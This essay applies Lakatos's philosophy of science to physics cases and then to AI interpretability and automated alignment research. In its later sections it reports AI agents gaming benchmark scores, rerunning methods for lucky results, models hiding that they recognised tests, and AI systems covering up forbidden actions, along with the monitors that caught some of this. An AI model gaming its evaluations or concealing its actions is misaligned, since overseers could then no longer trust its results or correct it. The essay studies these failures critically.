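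The bending of starlight, observed during the 1919 eclipse, was one of Lakatos's favourite examples of a new fact. General relativity predicted that light just grazing the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the figure calculated from Newton's theory. The eclipse made Einstein famous and drew attention to his theory. But when the historian Stephen Brush reported in 1989 on how physicists had discussed the result in print, he found little sign that they gave it extra weight because Einstein had predicted it. Some considered Mercury's motion better evidence, because astronomers had failed for decades to explain it in other ways, whereas nobody had yet had time to look for other explanations of the bending.

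That reasoning fits Bayes' rule, because trying to think of rival explanations helps people estimate how probable a result would be if the theory were false. Similarly, when an AI agent correctly predicts a surprising result, an overseer should allow time for someone to propose other causes.

These findings matter to Lakatos's test because it uses the judgements of leading scientists as its data, but they don't by themselves show that scientists were right to treat predictions as they did. If leading scientists gave no special credit for predicting facts that nobody had known, more of them look unreasonable by his original criterion. The later definitions of novelty fit their judgements better, because under those definitions theories can get full credit for Mercury and for Fresnel's fringes.

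### A collective test

Authors choose most historical examples to support a point. The philosopher Thomas Nickles said that case studies "can be too much like the Bible", in that a patient reader can find a passage to support almost anything. In the 1980s Arthur Donovan, Larry Laudan and Rachel Laudan organised a more systematic test. They published the results in 1988 as *Scrutinizing Science*, which came out in paperback in 1992.

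The organisers turned the claims of Kuhn, Lakatos, Paul Feyerabend and Larry Laudan about how science changes into a long list of separate statements. They used neutral wording so that the claims could be compared, replacing Kuhn's "paradigms" and Lakatos's "hard core", for example, with "guiding assumptions". Historians, philosophers and scientists then checked selected statements against episodes such as Lavoisier's chemistry, Ampère's work on electricity and the "polywater" affair, in which chemists thought they had found a new form of water.

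One of the statements was that scientists judge guiding assumptions largely by their success in predicting new facts. Another was that scientists will leave serious difficulties unsolved for years without giving up those assumptions. The case studies supported the second statement better than the first. These results support Lakatos's account of how scientists protect a hard core, but not his main criterion of progress. Kuhn's picture of sudden conversion also fit the evidence poorly. Carleton Perrin found that chemists who moved from phlogiston to Lavoisier's theory usually did so gradually, accepting parts of it before the whole.

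The project had weaknesses too, and Perry (2022) describes several of them in *Laudan, Laudan, Donovan, Ch 1 of Scrutinizing Science*. All the cases came from the physical sciences. Each had only one author, so nobody could check whether two historians would reach the same result. Rewriting the claims in neutral language also removed their advice about what scientists *should* do. Lakatos could therefore accept that Ampère's contemporaries cared little about new predictions and still maintain that they ought to have cared. Cushing compared some groups of the statements with recent theoretical physics and found that such tests may be "largely inconclusive".

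### Modified gravity or dark matter?

Most of these disputes are settled, but physicists are still arguing about one in which both sides have appealed to Lakatos. Stars and gas in the outer parts of spiral galaxies orbit faster than they should if the visible matter supplied all the gravity. Most cosmologists conclude that galaxies contain unseen "dark matter", which makes up about 85% of all matter in the standard model of cosmology. In 1983 Mordehai Milgrom proposed changing the law of gravity instead, in a theory called modified Newtonian dynamics, or MOND. Astronomers had faced a similar choice over the orbits of Uranus and Mercury, and an unseen mass was the right answer only for Uranus.

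In Newton's theory, a star that circles a mass M at a distance r, far outside most of the mass, has a speed v given by

v² = GM/r

so the speed should fall with distance. Milgrom introduced a new constant, a₀, of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. Wherever Newton's theory gives an acceleration g far smaller than a₀, MOND replaces it with √(g × a₀). Since g = GM/r² and an object moving in a circle has acceleration v²/r,

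v²/r = √(GMa₀)/r

v⁴ = GMa₀

The distance r has dropped out, so the speed stays the same however far out the star is. That fits the observations, but Milgrom designed the theory to give this result. The equation also implies that a galaxy's visible mass alone determines the speed, with the same constant for every galaxy. Astronomers have found a very regular relation of this kind. They have also found that bumps in a galaxy's distribution of light correspond to bumps in its rotation speeds. This is surprising if most of the mass is dark and need not follow the light.

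The astrophysicist David Merritt used Lakatos's criteria in a 2020 book to argue that MOND has progressed more than the standard model. Duerr and Wolf (2023) disagree in *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate*. They accept that MOND predicts the behaviour of galaxies better, but argue that neither Lakatos's criteria nor those of Popper, Kuhn or Laudan favour it overall. To describe the universe as a whole, MOND needs a further theory to replace general relativity, and evidence has ruled out several candidates. They also find MOND much more ad hoc than dark matter under Schindler's coherence account of ad hoc hypotheses. Dark matter also has a problem, because experiments designed to detect its particles directly have found nothing.

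Lakatos's rule that a new programme must also account for its rival's successes does not decide between dark matter and MOND. Dark matter better explains the radiation left over from the early universe, and MOND better explains the regularities in galaxies, so neither accounts for all of the other's successes. The rule also doesn't determine whether MOND's failed extensions belong to its programme. If they do, their refutations count against it, but without them MOND explains little about cosmology.

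Pairs of stars in very wide orbits should allow a more direct test, because their accelerations fall below a₀ and there is too little dark matter between them to affect the result. In 2023 and 2024, teams using data from the Gaia satellite reached opposite conclusions. They disagreed partly over how to handle pairs with a hidden third star. Lakatos's criteria cannot resolve that disagreement, because they apply only once people accept a test's result.

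### Errors in both directions

The table gives examples of verdicts that an assessor could have reached at the time using the criteria, and that later turned out badly. "Dropped wrongly" applies to an assessor who would have stopped work on any programme that was not progressive, which Lakatos did not recommend.

| Error | Programme | Evidence at the time | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backed wrongly | Phlogiston chemistry, 1780s | Joseph Priestley expected hydrogen to turn lead oxide back into metal, and it did | Lavoisier's theory replaced it |
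| Backed wrongly | Heat as a fluid, 1810s | Pierre-Simon Laplace used it to correct Newton's figure for the speed of sound | Physicists came to see heat as the motion of particles |
| Backed wrongly | Light as waves in an ether, 1819 | Arago saw the bright spot | The waves survived but the ether did not |
| Dropped wrongly | Copernican astronomy, before 1610 | No confirmed prediction of an unknown fact | The Earth does move |
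| Dropped wrongly | Continental drift, 1930s | Few confirmed new predictions and no accepted mechanism | Geologists accepted moving continents in the 1960s |
| Dropped wrongly | Environmental explanations of group differences in IQ, 1974 | Peter Urbach judged the programme degenerating | James Flynn reported large rises between generations in 1987 |

The IQ case is the most informative because someone applied the criteria before the outcome was known. Urbach, who worked with Lakatos's encouragement, judged that explanations based on heredity were progressing and those based on environment were not. Thirteen years later, Flynn showed that later generations scored much higher than earlier ones, which heredity could not explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the reversal an "own goal" for Lakatos's methodology. The other verdicts in the table were reconstructed by people who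 already knew the outcome.

The table shows that both kinds of error happen, but not how common they are, because historians tend to study famous successes and most failed programmes leave little trace. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 programmes eventually succeed, and that the criteria label 80% of the successes and 30% of the failures progressive. The label would then go to 80 successes and 270 failures, so it would be right only 23% of the time. If historians studied 50 of the successes and 10 of the failures, and the criteria performed at the same rates, the label would go to 40 successes and 3 failures and would appear to be right 93% of the time.

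Even the rates of 80% and 30% would be hard to estimate from the published cases. Successes with dramatic predictions make better stories, so historians are more likely to write about programmes that suit Lakatos's criteria. Philosophers looking for counterexamples have the opposite bias, and there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

Meehl proposed a remedy in 1992. Researchers would draw a random sample of episodes from the history of science, score each theory on features such as its record of new predictions, and calculate which features had gone with lasting success. An overseer could try something similar with abandoned and successful methods in machine learning, where many programmes run their course within a few years. Assessors would judge each method using only the papers published up to a certain date, without knowing what happened next. They might remember the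 well-known methods, so obscure ones would make a better test.

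## When is it reasonable to give up on a degenerating programme?

Lakatos did not advise scientists to drop a programme as soon as it stopped progressing, because degenerating programmes sometimes recover. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend thought this concession meant Lakatos's criteria ruled nothing out, since supporters of a failing programme can always say it will recover later. A time limit would prevent this, but any limit would be arbitrary, and Feyerabend asked why scientists who had already waited that long should not wait a little longer.

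### Prout's hypothesis

Prout's hypothesis of 1815, that atomic weights are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's, shows how long a recovery can take. By 1833 the chemist Edward Turner had measured chlorine at about 35.4 and concluded that the hypothesis was wrong. In the 1840s Charles Marignac suggested that the true unit might be half of hydrogen's weight, which would allow chlorine to be 35.5, and Jean-Baptiste Dumas later proposed a quarter. These repairs made the hypothesis easier to satisfy, because with a unit of one quarter every weight is within an eighth of a permitted value. An assessor who gave the programme forty years would have stopped supporting it before Stas rejected it in 1860.

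There was one encouraging sign. In 1901 the physicist Robert Strutt calculated that atomic weights lay closer to whole numbers than chance could easily explain, with odds of about one in a thousand. Frederick Soddy introduced the term "isotopes" for the different forms of an element in 1913, and by 1920 Francis Aston had identified chlorine's two, which occur in proportions of roughly 76% and 24%:

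0.76 × 35 + 0.24 × 37 ≈ 35.5

The recovery came from research on radioactivity and electrically charged gases. Further weighings of ordinary chlorine, however precise, would only have given 35.5 again. Deciding to keep an idea open is therefore separate from deciding to fund more of the same work on it.

### Lakatos's reply

In *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions*, Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused appraisal with advice. The criteria assess how a programme is doing, and scientists who know that it is degenerating may still choose to work on it. He thought it "perfectly rational to play a risky game" as long as the players do not deceive themselves about the risk. They must publicly admit that their predictions have failed or that they have made no new ones. He added that they would mostly have to work in private, because journals should reject their papers and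 research foundations should refuse to fund them.

The last part of this reply conflicts with the rest. Refusing money is a decision, and in a field that needs expensive equipment it can end a programme that would have recovered. But if nobody refuses anything, the verdict has no consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares that outcome to a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest them. Feyerabend dedicated *Against Method* to Lakatos as a "fellow-anarchist". Lakatos saw drafts of the argument during the last six years of his life, but his surviving letters to Feyerabend don't answer it. Alan Musgrave, who co-wrote the encyclopedia entry, tried to answer it in 1976, but the entry still calls the problem open.

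*String Theory and General Methodology* (Johansson and Matsubara, 2009) describes a reading of the criteria that Ian Hacking suggested in 1983. On his reading, they are rules for historians, who use them to reconstruct a past episode as a rational one. Scientists at the time may agree that degenerating programmes should be replaced, but they don't have enough information to apply the rule. This reading makes the criteria consistent but nearly useless to anyone who has to decide now. They may be more useful in automated research. When agents finish a line of work in two days, an overseer can examine dozens of completed lines, much as a historian would, before deciding whether to fund a similar one.

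### String theory and stagnation

Johansson and Matsubara also applied the criteria to string theory, a programme whose fate is still undecided. String theory treats particles as vibrations of tiny strings, in the hope of describing gravity and the other forces with one theory. Its usual version needs ten dimensions, so its supporters assume that six of them are too small to observe. They once hoped to derive the constants of nature, such as the strengths of the forces, from the theory, but found that it allows an enormous number of different values. Some responded by proposing that there are many universes, each with its own constants.

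Johansson and Matsubara judged string theory to be degenerating because string theorists had derived no new testable predictions and nothing in the programme's hard core suggested many universes. They did not recommend abandoning it, because they saw no progressive rival. The main alternative, loop quantum gravity, had no experimental support either. They added that choosing a less progressive programme is not irrational, since nobody has shown that scientists ought to minimise their risk of failure.

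Elsewhere in the same paper, they say that neither programme can really be called progressive or degenerating, because experimenters have not been able to test either one. Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, argues that such cases need a third category. A programme is stagnant if it meets four conditions:

- Researchers in the field agree that the wait for confirmation has become too long to call the programme progressive.
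- No rival programme is doing better.
- Something outside the researchers' control, such as cost or technology, prevents the tests. Bad predictions and bad methods do not count.
- The question is important enough to justify more work.

Branahl's examples come from fundamental physics. Theories that unify the forces other than gravity make some of their most distinctive predictions at energies of around 10¹⁵ GeV. Present colliders reach about 10⁴ GeV, and even a very generous estimate for future technology is 10⁷ GeV, a hundred million times too low. Direct tests of quantum gravity would need still more energy.

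The new category of stagnant programmes still needs a time limit. Branahl leaves it to each discipline's sense of how long confirmation should take, and concedes that whatever number one proposes, "Feyerabend wins". The fourth condition also counts continued funding and many young researchers as signs of value, so a programme could qualify partly by being fashionable. For an overseer, the most useful condition concerns what prevents the tests. The decisive test of some alignment methods has to wait because they are meant for AI systems that nobody has built yet. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, could test their explanation for the failure on Claude Sonnet 4 by letting the model reason before it chose between answers. If a team could easily run such a test but did not, it could not call its programme stagnant.

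However, researchers can't always tell when something outside a programme is limiting it. Chemists in 1860 thought they already had the measurement that would decide whether Prout's hypothesis was right, and nobody knew that they first needed to separate isotopes.

### Dividing a budget

Feyerabend's dilemma is about whether to continue or stop a programme, but someone with a budget can usually continue part of it and stop the rest. Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that a scientific community may do best by spreading its members over several methods, even when everyone agrees on which is the most promising. Each additional researcher tends to add less to a method that already has many.

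Suppose an overseer can pay for ten blocks of computing time and has two lines of research to choose from. Over the past month, line A produced three times as many confirmed new predictions as line B. Partly for that reason, the overseer puts the chance that the central idea is sound at 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B, and treats the two as independent. If an idea is sound, each block has a 0.3 chance of producing a decisive result. If it is not, no amount of work will produce one. When A gets n blocks and B gets the rest, the chance of at least one decisive result is

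1 − [1 − 0.6(1 − 0.7ⁿ)] × [1 − 0.2(1 − 0.7¹⁰⁻ⁿ)]

| Blocks for A | Blocks for B | Chance of a decisive result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 58.3% |
| 8 | 2 | 61.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 58.2% |
| 0 | 10 | 19.4% |

Keeping a fifth of the budget for the weaker line, B, is slightly better than giving everything to the stronger line, A, because each block that A uses without success makes its idea less likely to be sound. By Bayes' rule, six failures lower that probability from 0.6 to 0.15. The probability for B is still 0.2, so B should get the seventh block. If that block fails too, B's probability drops to just under 0.15 and the overseer should return to A.

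In this example, when to switch depends on how the two lines compare, so nobody has to set a time limit. If B did not exist, six failures would be no reason to leave A, unless the remaining chance of success was too small to justify the effort of another block.

The estimates are the weak point. Si and colleagues found that reviewers' ratings of research ideas barely predicted how the finished projects would score. But a reserve is most valuable when the overseer has overrated the favourite. If the true chance for A were 0.3, the reserve of two blocks would raise the total from 29% to 36%.

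The example also assumes that more work can settle the matter. In 1860, each block of work on Prout's hypothesis would have had almost no chance of producing a decisive result, even though the idea was largely right. The hypothesis deserved little money until physicists had new instruments, and a note to look at it again then. Branahl recommends a similar policy of "watch and wait" for a proposed particle collider that would cost about 20 billion dollars.

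### What patience costs when research is cheap

In most sciences, continuing a weak programme takes years of someone's working life. Branahl quotes the philosopher Richard Dawid, who wrote that theories in fundamental physics can now go without conclusive evidence for longer than a scientific career lasts. Chen and colleagues gave their agents at most 48 hours to work on each failure.

Cheaper research makes a reserve more attractive. Suppose the price of computing in the example falls by 90%, so the same budget buys 100 blocks. Spending all 100 on A cannot raise the chance of success above 60%, because A's idea may be wrong. Giving 20 to B raises it to 68%. The reserve now adds about eight percentage points, up from fewer than three.

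Stopping a programme also loses less when AI agents do the research. When people leave a programme, they take their skills with them, and a later generation may have to relearn them. With AI agents, an overseer can store their code, data and notes, and start new copies from them. A mistaken decision to stop is then easier to reverse, provided that someone has written down what evidence would justify restarting the programme.

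Cheaper computing does not reduce the time people spend checking results. If an overseer can assess only ten blocks' worth of results, that limit stays the same however many blocks the agents run. Branahl cites a 2021 study by Johan Chu and James Evans, who found that publishing too many papers in a field each year can slow the field's progress, because readers and reviewers have no attention left for unfamiliar ideas. Running many weak lines at once also makes it more likely that one will produce a lucky result that looks like a recovery. In alignment, a correction may come too late if people have already started relying on a model.

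### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Two AI companies have recently moved researchers away from long-running programmes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. People led both programmes, but an overseer of AI agents has to make the same kind of decision.

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each list as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped that each item would match a concept the model uses. Nobody has a list of the true concepts to check the dictionary against, so it was unclear how well the method worked.

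In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of sparse autoencoders on a practical task: recognising harmful requests, including some disguised with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious goals, they should already make something possible that simpler tools do not. The simpler tool in this test was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations fitted to labelled examples. They expected a classifier using only a few items from the autoencoder's dictionary to cope better with unfamiliar jailbreaks, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

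The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A classifier using a single dictionary item could not fit the training examples. With about twenty items, it fitted them and did well on similar requests, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders did help the team find accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, although Smith and colleagues thought they could probably have found these in other ways.

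The team then paused its fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues said this experiment alone would not have been enough to justify that decision, but other groups had reported similar disappointments. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match several results that had at first looked promising. A post about that research, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, describes how gains repeatedly disappeared once the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline.

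Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the jailbreak test did not address the main claims about sparse autoencoders. He argued that even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not give better classifiers, because the prediction also relied on the separate assumption that classifiers generalise better when they use only a few sensible concepts. This is Duhem's point about failed tests. It is a good reason not to drop the method over one experiment, but a weaker defence against many failures on different tasks. A member of the DeepMind team replied that if the method were as good as people had hoped, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases". Marks accepted much of this evidence, but thought that some of it should lower expectations for interpretability in general.

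By Lakatos's criteria, the team had made a new and risky prediction, and it failed. Together with the other negative results, this is good evidence that the ambitious version of the programme was degenerating. The programme's usual measures could have hidden this. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a later experiment on artificial data with known features, in which three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. Researchers could have kept improving the second figure without getting much closer to their goal.

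Smith and colleagues also did most of what Lakatos asked of people with a degenerating programme. They published the failures, kept the method as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour, and said they might return to it if someone made significant progress on its core problems. They suspected the field had invested too much in it, which is a claim about how to divide resources, but they did not tell others to stop.

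Others kept working on sparse autoencoders. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that the autoencoders are good at discovering unknown concepts, even if they are poor at acting on known ones. This explains the negative results after the fact, and on its own would be close to exception-barring. It would count as progress if the autoencoders later revealed concepts that nobody had suspected and other methods confirmed them. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* still called them a valuable tool and included a new variant.

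### Anthropic's change of priorities

The DeepMind team later made a broader change, which it announced in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to problems that bear directly on safety, and would measure progress on proxy tasks. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cited Anthropic's research on whether a Claude model recognises that it is being tested, in which a simple method of adjusting the model's activations worked better than complex ones.

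Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team's main aim had been to understand networks fully, by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these work together. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

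Several of the reasons concern urgency. AI companies partly rely on reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, but newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. Lindsey adds that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable.

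In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to turn an activation into a written description, and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers checked these findings with other techniques. On a benchmark for investigating a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with these descriptions did better than agents using the baseline methods.

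Anthropic's decision is harder to assess by Lakatos's criteria than DeepMind's. Lindsey doesn't list failed predictions that would make the search for complete explanations a degenerating programme. The search isn't stagnant in Branahl's sense either, because researchers can test such explanations on existing models. The main complaint is that it is too slow for the problems at hand, and Lakatos's criteria don't account for deadlines. Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it fits better, because Anthropic changed what its researchers pursue without declaring the old aim mistaken.

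The new method has not replaced the old programme in Lakatos's sense, because a description of an activation can show what a model is representing without explaining how the model computed it. The training also rewards descriptions only for helping to rebuild the activation, so they may contain errors. Lindsey says that tools of this kind, which Anthropic already uses for monitoring, are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

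Some new evidence also favoured more detailed explanations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, November 2026) summarised two posts by the interpretability company Goodfire on single neurons, the basic units of a network. Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders largely because single neurons seemed to respond to mixtures of unrelated things. Goodfire found that most neurons have only one identifiable role, and that discarding the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether this holds for their unpublished designs. If it does, the older approach of studying neurons directly would deserve a larger share of the budget than it has had since sparse autoencoders became popular.

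## How does the automated alignment research published so far score?

Humans carried out the programmes that Google DeepMind and Anthropic scaled back. AI agents have mostly worked on narrower problems, where they can measure their progress with a score. The two fullest accounts of their work are Anthropic's April 2026 study of weak-to-strong training and its August 2026 study of ten alignment failures.

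### The weak-to-strong study

In the April study, a weak model labelled a set of examples and a strong model learned from those labels, mistakes included. Wen and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR. It compares the strong model's accuracy after training with the weak teacher's accuracy and with a ceiling, the accuracy the strong model reaches when it learns from correct labels:

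PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right on 60% of the test items and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does worse has a negative score.

The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, about 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of roughly $18,000. With the teacher and ceiling in the example, those scores would mean accuracies of 64.6% and 79.4%. The human score is a modest baseline because the researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones.

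The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set therefore became a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. The 0.97 is not use-novel evidence, since the test scores helped select the method that produced it. Some agents also gamed the score by exploiting accidental patterns in the data or weaknesses in the scoring system. The researchers disqualified those entries, but they had not foreseen the tricks.

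Wen and colleagues got better evidence by testing two finished methods on the new tasks of judging whether mathematics solutions and computer code were correct. They could adjust a method's settings but not add or remove parts. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline for code. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

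The production trial on Claude Sonnet 4 gained 0.5 points, which was within noise. Accounts differ on which method the researchers tried. Anthropic and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* call it the agents' most effective method. Wen and colleagues say it was the label-correcting method, which had a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiments. If they are right, nobody has reported how the method with a PGR of 0.97 performs at production scale.

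### The study of ten alignment failures

Chen and colleagues built more safeguards into the August study. Four agents first surveyed the literature for each failure. Five others then proposed methods, each limited to about 30 minutes of training the target model on one processor. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks on which they were trying to improve results, but they never saw the test items and did not know that another benchmark would serve as the held-out test. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a more capable model. An automatic check also disqualified any method that significantly lowered the model's results in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

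Before training, the agent had to write a short paper describing the method, the reasons for it and the data. The system then froze the text, so the agent could not rewrite its reasons after seeing the score. The papers contained no results and had no section for forecasts. An example on sycophancy does include the expectation that training a model to hold its position will carry over to new questions where a user applies pressure, but it gives no figure and does not specify what result would count as failure.

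The table uses figures that Chen and colleagues published. It lists the best score on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve and on the held-out test.

| Failure | Share of gap closed | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the real goal) | 96% | Text adventures that set reward against ethics |
| Deception | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions planted in data) | 79% | Tasks with software tools |
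| Jailbreaks | 67% | An unfamiliar family of jailbreaks |
| Social bias | 60% | Two-person scenes with new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Another regulation, from one of the same benchmarks |
| Power seeking | 41% | Unseen games from one of the same benchmarks |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Repeated pushback over several turns |

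The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten held-out tests. Chen and colleagues then used the held-out results to choose among the leading methods, so they needed a fresh test for the ones they chose. They used Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the tested model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

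These gains depended on optimising for several benchmarks at once. One team of agents optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark and closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two benchmarks the team had not seen, its best method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. Three more teams each worked on a different jailbreak benchmark, and their winning methods also brought almost no average improvement on the measures they had not optimised for. With a single benchmark, it was also easy to improve the score by refusing more requests of every kind. On one of these benchmarks, methods that the researchers rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the methods they accepted.

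Climbing several benchmarks had limits too. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the ranking. Lower scores are safer.

| Method's place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement in the audit came from reaching the middle of the ranking. Later gains in benchmark score added little or nothing, although Chen and colleagues caution that four methods per failure are too few to show whether the benefit levels off.

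### What the agents tried

Most methods for a given failure had the same basic form. For sycophancy, 98% of methods used a single technique, and for power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. For jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents began with ordinary training on good examples and switched to preference optimisation once it scored better.

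In the April study, agents given different starting directions reached four times the human baseline, while agents without them soon settled on a few ideas and reached almost three times the baseline. In August, Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas for preventing jailbreaks. The extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods, and the scores did not improve. The two studies used different tasks and different Claude models, so they don't establish whether variety is worth adding.

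The methods also became more complicated over time for all ten failures, according to Claude Sonnet 5's ratings. More complicated methods scored higher overall, but mainly because they came later in the run. Among methods from the same stage, the link between complexity and score was weaker or reversed. In the April study, complexity levelled off while the score kept rising.

In one set of experiments on sycophancy, agents that could use any data but only ordinary training on examples closed 4.5% of the gap. Adding self-distillation, in which a model learns to match the output of another copy of itself (the teacher), raised this to 18.7%. With no restrictions, agents reached 26.4%, usually by adjusting the teacher's internal activations to make it less sycophantic. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training objective mattered more than the data, but they ran each version only once and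 on one model.

They also did two extra runs in which an AI judge with web search blocked any proposal it did not find surprising enough. The winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas were rated 36 and 41, respectively. For power seeking, the more novel method was much safer in the audit. For sycophancy, it had the better benchmark score but did worse in the audit, where it barely improved on the untrained model. By Lakatos's standard, the originality of a method does not count as progress, because the relevant novelty is in what a programme predicts.

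### People, cheating and a larger model

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the researchers could not see a score and try again, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy results. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs and the human ideas only 20%, but this compares the agents' best methods with average human ones. The agents' best method was about 20% better than the best human idea.

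The agents did about as well in 30 further runs that started from a human idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. Agents in both sets of runs had read the same human research beforehand, so the result doesn't show that they could manage without that research.

A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent reran an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. None of the flagged attempts became a reported method.

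Finally, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent could only create training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Its best dataset had only about 2,400 examples.

That comparison is less impressive than it looks. In the main experiments nobody had optimised for Petri, but here the agent was trying to raise the Petri score, so the 65% is a result on the measure it was optimising. The agent also searched afresh on the larger model, so the trial did not test whether methods discovered on small models carry over to a production model, which is where the April method had failed.

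### Scoring the two studies

| | Weak-to-strong study | Ten-failure study |
|---|---|---|
| What was risked in advance | Two finished methods on new tasks, and one in production training | Held-out benchmarks, audits and larger models |
| What held elsewhere | The best method on mathematics and partly on code, the second on mathematics only, and no clear gain in production | Improvement on all ten held-out benchmarks, in almost all audits and on larger models |
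| What was added only to raise the score | Shortcuts and lucky runs, where the researchers caught them | Repeated runs of unchanged methods, and perhaps many of the late refinements |

The August study does better on prediction. If a method that merely fitted its own benchmarks had a 50% chance of improving the held-out one, all ten methods would succeed about one time in 1,024. If the tests were so alike that the chance was 80%, all ten would succeed about one time in nine. The single-benchmark teams' results suggest that the chance is closer to 50% when the benchmarks differ, but for privacy and power seeking, the held-out data came from a benchmark that the agents were already optimizing for.

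The April transfers were riskier and the results more mixed. The researchers could adjust each method's settings for the new tasks, so part of the 0.94 on mathematics is accommodation by Worrall's test. Wen and colleagues also found that methods exploiting patterns in the mathematics and code data still passed tests on harder problems of the same kind. A held-out test can therefore fail to expose a shortcut that also works on the held-out problems.

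In both studies, people chose the risky tests, and the agents made few risky predictions of their own. An overseer could easily change this by adding two lines to the frozen paper, one giving the expected range of the held-out score and the other a condition under which the method should fail. Freezing the text stops an agent from adjusting its reasons to the next result, but an agent writing its hundredth paper has read the results of the previous ninety-nine, and its reasons could still be fitted to those.

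The best repair in either study also came from people. Wen and colleagues thought that the agents' methods exploited quirks of the data they were developed on, and in April they recommended that agents optimize against several datasets and that researchers test the results on entirely new ones. If they were right, methods developed on varied benchmarks should carry over to new tests, and those developed on a single benchmark usually should not. Chen and colleagues found both patterns in August, which makes the repair progressive by Lakatos's standard. The evidence would be stronger if someone had stated the prediction in advance and repeated the production trial.

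The agents' own repairs are harder to credit. Many of the parts they added protected the model's general abilities, which Lakatos's standard also requires, since a new version must keep what the old one got right. But scores for following instructions still fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The automatic check allowed these drops because they were within the margin of error. With samples of that size, it could only detect losses of more than about 11 to 13 points. In another version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen and colleagues say that the methods "largely" preserved general ability, and they drop "reliably" from the title. This narrower claim fits the evidence better but adds no content.

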